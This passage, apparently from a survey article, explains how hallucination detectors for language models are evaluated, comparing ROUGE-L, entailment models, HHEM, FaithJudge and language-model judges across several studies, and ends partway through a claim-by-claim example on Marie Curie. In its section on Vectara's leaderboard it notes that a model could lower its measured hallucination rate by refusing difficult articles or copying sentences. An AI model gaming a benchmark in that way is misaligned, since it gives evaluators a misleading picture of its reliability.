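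To see which labels were better, three people checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. They agreed much more closely with GPT-4o mini (0.723) than with ROUGE-L (0.142). *The Illusion of Progress* does not name the agreement statistic, but the precision and recall it reports match Cohen's kappa for a sample with 70 hallucinated answers. Each method caught 67 of the 70, but GPT-4o mini also flagged 24 of the 130 sound answers, and ROUGE-L flagged 100 of them. One passage in the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations, but the paper's figures show the reverse. The team deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L's agreement with human judgements is probably higher than 0.142 on ordinary answers.

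The next table gives AUROC scores averaged over the three datasets, without sample answers in the prompt.

| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
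| Length of the answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length is the best detector of hallucinations. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy does best for both models, and Eigenscore and eRank lose much of their apparent advantage.

Among the established detectors, perplexity had the largest drop, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower score, but it is 31.5% of the original score. Since guessing scores 0.5, it may be more useful to say that perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

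The answers that GPT-4o mini labelled as hallucinated also tended to be longer, so the link between length and hallucination is not purely an artefact of ROUGE. With sample answers in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of ten answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues conclude that length often matches or beats more complicated detectors. It beat several in this test, but semantic entropy did better than every length measure for both models. Some of the link may also come from refusals, which the team counted as hallucinations. A refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer like "Paris", and Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in this setting. Mistral refused only 117, so refusals are unlikely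 to explain much of its result.

In another test, the team repeated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their content. With ROUGE-L labels, the AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four, even though the detector was no better at finding false statements.

### Random errors and shared errors

Bad labels do not always favour one detector over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens when labelling errors are unrelated to a detector's scores. Let $A$ be the detector's true AUROC, $a$ the share of "correct" labels that are right, and $b$ the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right. Their result simplifies to

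$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (A - 0.5)(a + b - 1).$$

If 90% of the labels of each kind are right, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74, and one with a true AUROC of 0.70 scores 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.5, but the better detector still scores higher.

For Mistral, detectors scored higher against the less accurate ROUGE-L labels. A shared bias is a more likely cause than random label errors, which would lower the scores. ROUGE-L gives long answers low scores, and several detectors rate long answers as uncertain. Both therefore flag the same long answers, whether or not they contain anything false, and this agreement raises the detectors' scores.

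Santilli and colleagues tested this with eight detectors, seven labelling rules, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the detectors depended on the labelling rule. Counting an answer's tokens or characters was competitive under most of the rules based on text similarity, but came last when language models did the labelling. Four people also labelled each of 450 answers. Language-model judges agreed most with these human labels, followed by the version of ROUGE-L that requires a recall of 1. Some other overlap rules showed no agreement because their thresholds were badly chosen, and the best threshold varied between datasets.

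Part of the problem with ROUGE is the fixed threshold. Janiak and colleagues compared five text metrics with GPT-4o mini's labels when the prompt had no sample answers. ROUGE separated correct from hallucinated answers best, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. The scores are therefore informative, but applying a threshold of 0.3 loses much of this information when answers are long.

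The two teams disagree about how well answer length detects hallucinations when a language model labels the answers, perhaps because their prompts differed. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which probably made right and wrong answers similar in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", so a long answer may have been a sign that the model had no name or date to give.

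Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges but advise checking their labels against human judgments before using them on a new task. They also warn that bias could return if the same model serves as the judge and as part of the detector.

For their own human labels, annotators decided only whether an answer meant the same as the reference, and were told not to use outside knowledge. Extra detail was acceptable unless it introduced a contradiction. Under these instructions, "1889, designed by Le Corbusier" could be marked correct as the date of the Eiffel Tower. Agreement with such labels shows that a judge can match an answer to a reference, but not that it can find false details in the rest of the answer.

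### The same answers under different instructions

Valjakka and colleagues tested judges against labels for factual correctness, which do reflect those details. They took 300 questions in total from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. A human annotator labelled 401 of the 900 answers, or 45%, as hallucinated.

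Seven language models then judged the answers under different prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination was any claim that the reference contradicts or does not support, and judges were told not to use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a detail missing from the reference was not a hallucination if it was true. Judges were told to flag contradictions and specific false details, and to work through five yes-or-no questions.

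The table shows each judge's kappa with the human labels, as a range across the three answering models. The hallucination rates are calculated from the published error counts and cover all 900 answers.

| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | Rate, faithfulness prompt | Rate, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 to 0.306 | 0.619 to 0.779 | 86% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 to 0.530 | 0.626 to 0.770 | 71% | 44% |
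| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 to 0.592 | 0.601 to 0.686 | 58% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 to 0.740 | 0.706 to 0.764 | 49% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 to 0.376 | 0.428 to 0.607 | 70% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 to 0.567 | 0.496 to 0.623 | 58% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.227 to 0.370 | 0.218 to 0.470 | 57% | 19% |

The same answers can therefore have a hallucination rate from 19% to 86%, depending on the judge and its instructions. GPT-5.4's verdicts changed the most between prompts. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 381 of the 499 sound answers, including 144 of Mistral's 147. With the factual prompt, it flagged only 76 sound answers but missed 47 real hallucinations instead of 4. It still made far fewer mistakes in total with the factual prompt.

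A judge can come close to the human rate and still get many individual labels wrong. GPT-5-mini's 44% with the factual prompt is almost exactly the human figure because its 58 false positives and 66 missed hallucinations nearly cancel out.

Claude Opus 4.7 changed little and agreed closely with the human labels under both prompts, but this does not necessarily make it the better judge. The faithfulness prompt told judges to flag unsupported claims even if they were true. GPT-5.4 seems to have done so, whereas Opus 4.7 apparently kept applying something closer to factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels for faithfulness, so their data can't show which model followed that instruction more accurately. The data do show that two highly capable judges can apply the same definition very differently.

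Llama-3-8B had the opposite problem. With the factual prompt, it missed 260 of the 401 hallucinated answers, even though it had passed all six simple cases the team used to check whether judges understood the prompt. One of those cases was a correct answer with a false detail added. Passing a few simple cases is evidently a poor guide to how a small judge will handle real answers.

The two prompts differ in layout as well as definition, because only the factual one has a list of questions to work through. To separate these effects, the team also wrote a short factual prompt and a structured faithfulness prompt, and had GPT-5-mini judge all 900 answers with each of the four prompts.

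| Definition in the prompt | Kappa, short version | Kappa, structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the definition. The short factual prompt has only a two-sentence definition and no list of questions. The definition ends, "Information absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is true." A longer version with rules for unusual cases brought no consistent gain either.

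### Removing the elaborations

If judges with the faithfulness prompt are objecting to true but unsupported details, removing those details should reduce false positives. Valjakka and colleagues tried this on 140 answers that two annotators had both labelled as sound. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cut each answer down to its core, and was allowed only to delete words. People then checked that the core still gave the same answer, and rejected two of the 140.

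The average length of the remaining 138 answers fell from 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). It cleared 45 of the original 73 after they were shortened, and flagged 4 answers that it had not flagged before. One model had correctly said that the River Yarra flows through Melbourne, and had added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. GPT-5-mini flagged the full answer but not the shortened one.

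This is good evidence that elaboration causes many of the false positives, because each answer was compared with a shorter version of itself. Elaboration does not account for all of them, since 28 answers stayed flagged after the cuts. The people checking the shortened answers looked only at whether the core answer had survived, so some may still have contained extra material.

### Word overlap and entailment on the same 900 answers

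Valjakka and colleagues also tested three methods that do not use a language model as a judge in this way. The first two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, so near-synonyms can match. For both, the team chose thresholds on two thirds of the answers and tested them on the remaining third. The third method was an entailment model that labelled an answer as hallucinated if it estimated the probability that the reference entailed the answer to be below 0.5.

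| Method | Kappa | Sound answers flagged (of 499) | Hallucinated answers missed (of 401) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.353 to 0.473 | 63 | 195 | 30% |
| BERTScore | 0.318 to 0.486 | 146 | 123 | 47% |
| Strict entailment | 0.025 to 0.053 | 468 | 6 | 96% |

Here ROUGE-L mostly misses hallucinations, whereas in the study by Janiak and colleagues it mostly flagged sound answers. The difference comes largely from the threshold. The best thresholds for these answers were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3. An answer of 48 words, the average for the sound answers in the shortening test, can reach 0.3 only if the reference has at least nine words. At a threshold of 0.03, a 65-word answer that includes a one-word reference passes, whatever else it contains. With a longer reference, sharing a word such as "the" may be enough. No threshold brought ROUGE-L's kappa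 above 0.483 for any of the answering models.

Strict entailment is close to a literal version of the faithfulness criterion. A reference that says only "Melbourne" does not entail that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria, so the model flags the answer. Many of the 468 flags might therefore be right for a benchmark meant to measure faithfulness. Lowering the threshold to 0.01, the best value for these answers, raised kappa only to between 0.217 and 0.395.

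### How far the results reach

The models that wrote the answers have only about 7 to 9 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably add more true details and fewer false ones, which could make a faithfulness prompt even more misleading as a test of factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues did not test this. All their questions were in English and had short reference answers.

One annotator produced all 900 labels, and the team did not use the second person's 300 labels to correct them. The kappa between the two people was 0.808 (95% confidence interval 0.729 to 0.879). The best judge scored 0.779, which falls inside that interval, so small differences between the leading judges may partly reflect the first annotator's habits. The change in GPT-5.4's results is much too large for this to explain.

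Longer answers were harder to label. With the factual prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the main annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. They disagreed on 20–23% of another 258 answers that stopped mid-text at a length limit. The second annotator also disagreed with the main annotator more often on these unfinished answers, but the increase was smaller than for the judges.

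## Automatic metrics for text with a source document

A summary of a news story, or a chatbot's answer based on retrieved web pages, is supposed to rest on a supplied text, so evaluations usually measure faithfulness to that text. The judge has a whole document as evidence, rather than the word or two a trivia benchmark provides, so it is fairer to ask whether the evidence supports every detail. The longer evidence also makes checking harder, because a program has to find the relevant lines and decide whether they support what the model wrote.

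### Scoring a summary with an entailment model

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To check a summary, a program uses text from the document as the premise and a sentence from the summary as the hypothesis.

Suppose an article has three sentences:

1. Maria Lopez opened the bakery in 1998.
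2. She sold it eleven years later to a rival, Stone & Sons.
3. The new owners cut 40 jobs.

The program compares each summary sentence with each article sentence and keeps the highest entailment probability it finds. It then averages these over the summary. If the document's sentences are $d_1, d_2, \dots$ and the summary has $n$ sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_i\, P(d_i \text{ entails } s_j).$$

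SummaC, a method from 2022, combines scores for pairs of sentences in this way. The probabilities below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Summary sentence | Highest probability | What a reader needs to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez opened the bakery in 1998. | 0.98 | Sentence 1 |
| Lopez sold the bakery in 2009. | 0.12 | Sentences 1 and 2, and some arithmetic |
| Stone & Sons laid off 40 people. | 0.35 | Sentences 2 and 3, and a paraphrase |

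The average is 0.48, so with a cutoff of 0.5 the program flags a summary that most readers would accept. The second sentence fails because no single line of the article gives the year of the sale. The third fails partly because "the new owners" means nothing without the line before it, and partly because of the paraphrase. (Strictly, a firm can cut jobs by leaving posts empty, so some readers would flag that sentence too.)

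Giving the model the whole article would solve the first problem here, but it doesn't work for long documents. Researchers train entailment models mostly on pairs of short texts, and many accept no more than 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Text beyond the limit is cut off, so a true summary of the last page looks unsupported. AlignScore, a method from 2023, splits the document into chunks longer than a sentence to keep more of the context together, but a claim that draws on two distant chunks can still be marked unsupported.

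Averaging sentence scores causes a different error, because it can hide an invented sentence. If nine sentences in a summary score 0.95 and one invented sentence scores 0.05, the average is 0.86 and the summary passes. Using the lowest score instead would catch the invented sentence, but a single mistake by the entailment model could then fail a faithful summary, and this risk grows with the summary's length.

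Entailment models can also be too lenient with a false claim that reuses the source's wording. For example, "Stone & Sons opened the bakery in 1998" is false but repeats almost all of the article's first sentence. Kulkarni and colleagues cite earlier research that found many metrics for summaries and dialogue rely on word overlap and length.

### HHEM and MiniCheck

Vectara's detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), is a small model trained to compare a summary with its source document. It reads the two together and outputs a probability that they are consistent. Simon Hughes led its development. The first version started from Microsoft's language model DeBERTa. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it was trained first on entailment data and then on summaries.

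Later versions handle longer documents and more languages. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, version 2.0 dates from April 2024 and covers English, French and German. Vectara announced version 2.1 in the same piece, along with a version that anyone can download. The downloadable model has only 110 million parameters. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) name one of its training sets but keep the other details confidential because most of the team worked at Vectara.

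A trained detector needs many labelled examples of hallucination, which people are slow to produce. MiniCheck, a detector from 2024, avoids this work by training on artificial examples written by GPT-4. It comes in several sizes, including one with 7 billion parameters.

### Metrics that fail on a new dataset

A detector may learn patterns specific to its training data and do badly on other data. Kulkarni and colleagues tested for this with labelled responses from two benchmarks, Begin and HaluEval. Begin contains conversations, taken from three older dialogue datasets, in which a model had to rely on a supplied passage. HaluEval contains answers and dialogue turns, some of them hallucinations that ChatGPT wrote on request. The team also used 37 models, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, to generate new responses for two other datasets, TruthfulQA and FaithDial.

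The paper's metrics included word overlap, an entailment-based classifier trained on dialogue called Critic, and a consistency evaluator from the UniEval suite. Knowledge-BERTScore compares the meaning of the words in a response with those in the supplied passage. Another metric, Q², generates questions from the response, answers them from the passage and checks whether the answers match. The judge labelled "GPT-4" in the paper's headline result was GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

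The table gives weighted F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated responses that are flagged). Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound responses, weighted by the number of responses in each group.

| Dataset | Critic | GPT-4o mini | UniEval consistency | Knowledge-BERTScore | Q² |
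|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin, CMU-Dog | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Begin, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Begin, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

Critic did well on all three Begin datasets but no better than guessing on HaluEval, even on its dialogues. Q² showed the opposite pattern, doing well on HaluEval and poorly on Begin. GPT-4o mini had the best average score, 0.74, and never fell to the level of guessing, but two of the cheaper metrics easily beat it on HaluEval's question-answering examples.

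Some of the good scores don't show that a metric can detect hallucination. On CMU-Dog, UniEval's evaluator labelled 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinated. About 83% of the responses were hallucinated, so flagging everything resulted in a weighted F1 of 0.75. On TopicalChat, flagging everything scored 0.74, above GPT-4o mini's 0.71. Its balanced accuracy would have been about 0.5 on both datasets.

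The metrics also ranked the responses differently. Kulkarni and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman correlation and found little or no correlation between most pairs of metrics. On Begin, UniEval's evaluator and GPT-4o mini had a moderate negative correlation, so responses that one rated highly tended to get lower ratings from the other.

The choice of metric also affects conclusions about models. Only GPT-4o mini consistently detected an effect of model size on hallucination, and Knowledge-BERTScore results sometimes got worse as models grew. Some of Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. Knowledge-BERTScore rated them low because a refusal shares little with the passage, while Critic and GPT-4o mini rated them higher. A developer comparing Gemma with another model could therefore favor either one, depending on the metric.

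### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara has used HHEM since 2023 to compare models on a fixed set of articles. The original set had about 1,000 articles, with a median length of 217 words. By 2025 the best models had similar results, so late that year Vectara replaced the set with 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are difficult texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device. The articles are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

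Each model gets an article and instructions to summarise it using only the information in the passage, without inferring anything. The summary can't exceed 20% of the article's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a set sentence saying it can't summarise it. HHEM then scores each summary, and the published rate is the share of written summaries that score below 0.5. By May 2026 the leaderboard was using HHEM-2.3, a commercial version, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*.

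Because refusals don't count, a model could lower its hallucination rate by refusing difficult articles. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and its chart of the 25 best models at launch included only those that had summarised at least 95%. It also publishes the average summary length, which is useful because, as Tamber and colleagues point out, a model that simply copied sentences from the article would never hallucinate.

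At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Vectara noted that several of these were "thinking" models, which work through a problem before replying. Such models may have higher rates because they draw more conclusions from what they read. The prompt forbids this, but entailment-trained detectors also make mistakes on such conclusions, so the rates alone can't show whether the models broke the rule or HHEM misread valid inferences.

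HHEM flagged 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries, so at most 3.3% of the summaries can be false positives. The flag rate doesn't limit how many hallucinations HHEM missed. If HHEM detected only half of the summaries with hallucinations and had no false positives, Flash-Lite's true rate would be 6.6%. For Gemini 3 Pro, anywhere from none to all of the 13.6% flagged could be false positives.

### FaithBench

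In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how well detectors handle difficult cases. They took summaries by ten models from eight families from the older version of Vectara's leaderboard and ran five detectors on them: HHEM-2.1-Open, two entailment-based programs from Google, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They kept articles on which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. They then removed garbled passages and sports reports full of unfamiliar terms, which left 75 articles and 750 summaries for people to annotate. Some of the leaderboard's passages were deliberate traps, such as a text that combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

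Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every suspect phrase and gave it one of three labels. A *benign* hallucination is absent from the article but supported by common knowledge or logic, so a reader would accept it. An *unwanted* one contradicts the article, or is neither supported by it nor true. A *questionable* one is a case on which reasonable people might disagree. Each summary received the worst label that any annotator gave to any phrase in it.

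| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 79% | 85% |

These rates apply only to hard articles and are far higher than a random sample would give. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 25 points better than Qwen2.5-7B if only unwanted hallucinations count, but less than 3 points better if benign ones count too. Claude is therefore much better for avoiding false statements, but only slightly better for strict faithfulness to the source.

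Even the specialists found the labelling hard. When they worked separately, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was as low as 0 in some cases. After they discussed their disagreements, with nobody required to change their labels, alpha was 0.749 for telling unwanted from consistent summaries and 0.582 when questionable ones formed a third category.

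The best detector, RAGAS, which had GPT-4o check each summary in pieces, reached a balanced accuracy of only 62%. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52%, barely above chance. For nine of the thirteen detectors, more than 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector passed as consistent. This is partly because unwanted hallucinations were the largest group, but it also suggests that detectors understate the hallucination rate on hard material. MiniCheck's mistakes were more evenly divided because it flagged more summaries of both kinds.

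Bao and colleagues chose the summaries in a way that guaranteed low scores for some of these detectors. If five detectors split three to two on a summary, at most three of them can be right, so their average accuracy on it is 60% at best. But AlignScore and MiniCheck were not used to select the summaries and also did little better than chance, so the summaries are probably inherently hard to judge.

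Tamber and colleagues later scored many of the same detectors on ordinary collections too. They left out FaithBench's benign and questionable summaries, which should have made the task easier. AggreFact, in the table, contains summaries by models older than ChatGPT, and TofuEval contains newer models' summaries of meetings.

| Balanced accuracy, whole summaries | AggreFact | TofuEval | FaithBench |
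|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 73% | 57% | 50% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 77% | 69% | 53% |
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 74% | 54% | 55% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80% | 79% | 56% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80% | 82% | 63% |

The five detectors' scores are within 8 points of one another on AggreFact, but the gap between the best and worst is about 27 points on TofuEval, so a detector's score on older summaries is a poor guide to its accuracy on newer ones. Most FaithBench passages are between about 100 and 400 words long, so it can't be used to measure how accurately HHEM judges summaries of the longest documents on the current leaderboard.

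### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, which gives a language model judge the article, other models' summaries of it, and human annotations of those summaries. The annotations identify the hallucinated phrases, the lines of the article they relate to and the label each phrase received. The judge then assesses a new summary of the same article. Different models may well make the same mistake when summarizing an article, so the annotations show the judge where to look.

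In the FaithBench test, FaithJudge received nine annotated summaries of an article and judged the tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. The same model also had the best result without annotations, 68.8%. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and cleared 176 of the 203 consistent ones. With more examples, it caught more hallucinations but also wrongly flagged slightly more consistent summaries. The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, another annotated collection, where accuracy rose from 80% to 85% for summaries and from 82% to 85% for answers to questions.

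Tamber and colleagues also compared how different methods ranked the ten models. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered six differently from the human annotations, and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard ordered sixteen differently. This comparison may exaggerate FaithJudge's improvement, because the leaderboard ranks that Bao and colleagues had published earlier put only five pairs in the wrong order when all types of hallucination counted. The two papers combined the annotators' labels differently, one by majority and the other by worst label, and the leaderboard may also have changed between the two papers.

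FaithJudge's ranking of models varies less from judge to judge than its hallucination rates do. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each judged all three models on the same 511 items. Gemini found hallucinations in 29 of o3-mini's responses (6%), o3-mini found them in 64 (13%), and Llama found them in 94 (18%). All three judges ranked Llama third and differed only on which of the other two came first, and none ranked itself first.

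FaithJudge's main drawback is that people must annotate several summaries of each article before it can use that article. It can then assess any number of new models on those articles, but it can't be used on a company's own documents without more annotation. If the articles are fixed and public, developers could also train their models on them.

### Additions that are true but absent from the source

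FaithJudge often missed benign hallucinations, classifying 50 of the 84 summaries in that group as free of hallucination. When Tamber and colleagues had it sort summaries into consistent, benign and unwanted, it labelled only 10 of the 84 as benign and 51 as consistent.

Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*. They call an addition a *factual hallucination* if it is true but missing from the source, and a *non-factual hallucination* if it is false. The judge has to decide whether the source supports the addition and, if not, whether the addition is true.

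Existing datasets had few factual hallucinations, so the team made their own from summaries that people had already judged correct. They picked out a name in each summary and added a short description from the database Wikidata. For example, one summary mentions a hospital in Belfast. Adding "a city of the United Kingdom" creates a factual hallucination, because the description is true but isn't in the article. Adding "a city in America" creates a non-factual one. The resulting dataset, FHSumBench, has 1,336 summaries. About a third contain a factual hallucination, a third contain a non-factual one, and a third have nothing added.

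GPT-4o sorted them into the three groups with an average F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Asking it to think step by step made almost no difference. Larger models weren't reliably better either. In the Qwen2.5 family, performance rose with size up to 32 billion parameters, but the 72-billion version did no better than the 32-billion one.

Qi and colleagues read 30 of GPT-4o's mistakes from the step-by-step test. In 19 of them, GPT-4o reported no hallucination, either because it used its own knowledge to justify the added words or because it assumed they were faithful. For example, it accepted the phrase about Belfast because Belfast is in the United Kingdom. In nine others, it called a true addition false for lack of evidence, and in the remaining two its reasoning was faulty.

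This could also explain why GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models all did worse on FaithBench with a step-by-step prompt than with a simple one. Bao and colleagues suggested that the models were misleading themselves as they reasoned. A judge that reasons at length has more chances to bring in facts from outside the article. Still, OpenAI's reasoning models did better on FaithBench than GPT-4o did with the same prompts, so reasoning does not always make a judge worse.

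Separating the two questions helped somewhat. In the most successful method, the judge first looked for support in the article, then worked out what was missing and looked that up elsewhere. This corrected 11 of the 19 cases in which GPT-4o had found no hallucination, and raised its F1 on the whole benchmark to 0.50. However, Wikipedia had usable entries for only 55% of the names, so the team had GPT-4o write the background information. When GPT-4o was also the judge, it was therefore relying on its own knowledge rather than on an external source.

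FHSumBench is an artificial test because every addition is a short description attached to a name, whereas models more often add causes, dates or conclusions. A judge might also reasonably treat "a city of the United Kingdom" as too trivial to count. Still, the study shows that a judge given the document does not necessarily measure faithfulness. A leaderboard using such a judge would partly measure factual correctness, and would overrate a model that often adds true details missing from the document.

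### Long documents

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, reviewed 23 datasets used to test hallucination detectors. They looked for seven desirable properties in each: hallucinations that arose naturally, test labels checked by people, long source texts, training labels with realistic errors, both contradictions and unsupported additions, responses from several models, and several subject areas. None had all seven. The biggest gaps were long source texts and realistic labelling errors.

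Natural hallucinations matter because artificial ones can be much easier to detect. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as a detector, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's question-answering data, where ChatGPT had been asked to write the hallucinations. The same procedure gave 0.67 on RAGTruth, where models had hallucinated without being asked to.

The team's own benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers by three models to questions that came with a source text. The texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Between two and six people labelled each sentence, and 35% of the answers were hallucinated. Labelling was difficult here too. After training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89%.

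Chen and colleagues compared several detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, which has a model produce more answers to the same question and checks whether they are consistent with the first. Every detector did worse on long texts.

| F1 by length of source text | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
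| Trained Mistral detector | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A program that flagged every answer in TRIVIA+ as hallucinated would have an F1 of 0.52. Two of these detectors do no better than this program on sources longer than a few pages, if hallucinations are about as common among the long texts as in the rest.

Vectara's leaderboard shows higher hallucination rates for longer articles. Models probably make more mistakes with them, but if HHEM also becomes less accurate as articles get longer, some of the increase could come from HHEM's own errors. Checking a sample of the longest summaries by hand would show how much.

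### Errors in the labels

TRIVIA+ also includes four sets of deliberately flawed labels, so that researchers can see how labelling errors affect a detector's score. In one set, a language model replaced the human annotators, and 75% of its labels were correct. Another set flips 15% of the correct labels at random. The other two restore labels from annotators whom the majority had overruled, until 15% of the labels are wrong.

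| Measured F1 | Correct labels | Language model's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Judge, no examples | 0.69 | not applicable | 0.61 |
| Judge with three examples | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Judge with a machine-improved prompt | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Trained Mistral detector | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Random errors lowered every score, as expected from the formula by Santilli and colleagues. The language model's labels raised every score, two of them by a large amount. Those labels appear to be the verdicts of the judge in the second row, which would explain why its score is missing and why its accuracy is also 75%. The judge with three examples is nearly the same system with a slightly longer prompt, so its 0.93 mostly measures how often a model agrees with itself. Anyone who checks a language-model judge against labels from a similar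 model could conclude that it is nearly perfect, even if its true F1 is 0.69, as it is for this one.

Restoring the overruled annotators' labels had a milder effect. Scores hardly changed when all the restored labels came from the same few people, and most fell by about 0.05 when they came from randomly chosen annotators.

Flawed labels do less damage in training than in testing. The judges given only a few labelled examples were almost unaffected. The Mistral detector, trained on the whole training set, dropped from an F1 of 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64. Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that systematic errors, unlike random ones, hurt detectors significantly. Both kinds of error lowered the Mistral detector's F1 by about the same amount. Its accuracy fits their statement better, since it stayed at 73% with random flips and fell to between 68% and 70% with the other three sets.

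## How claim-by-claim judging works

In claim-level judging, a program splits a response into short statements, checks each one and reports the share that pass or fail. A biography with one wrong date therefore gets a different score from one that a model invented entirely, whereas a judge who gives one verdict on the whole text would label both the same.

### One paragraph through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks a model about Marie Curie and it replies:

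> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with her husband, and another in Chemistry eight years later. Few careers in science are more inspiring. She died in Paris in 1934.

A language model splits the text being checked into claims that each contain one piece of information. Nobody could verify "She won another in Chemistry eight years later" without the surrounding text, so the model rewrites it with the name, the prize and the year. It then drops any claim that evidence could not settle, such as an opinion about inspiring careers. For each remaining claim, a program fetches passages from the web or from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia. A judge reads the claim next to those passages and decides whether they support it.

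| After splitting | After rewriting | What the evidence says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | No change | Born in Warsaw on November 7, 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | No change | Same passage | Supported |
| She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Marie Curie, Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel shared the prize | Supported |
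| She won it with her husband | Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband | Same passage | Supported |
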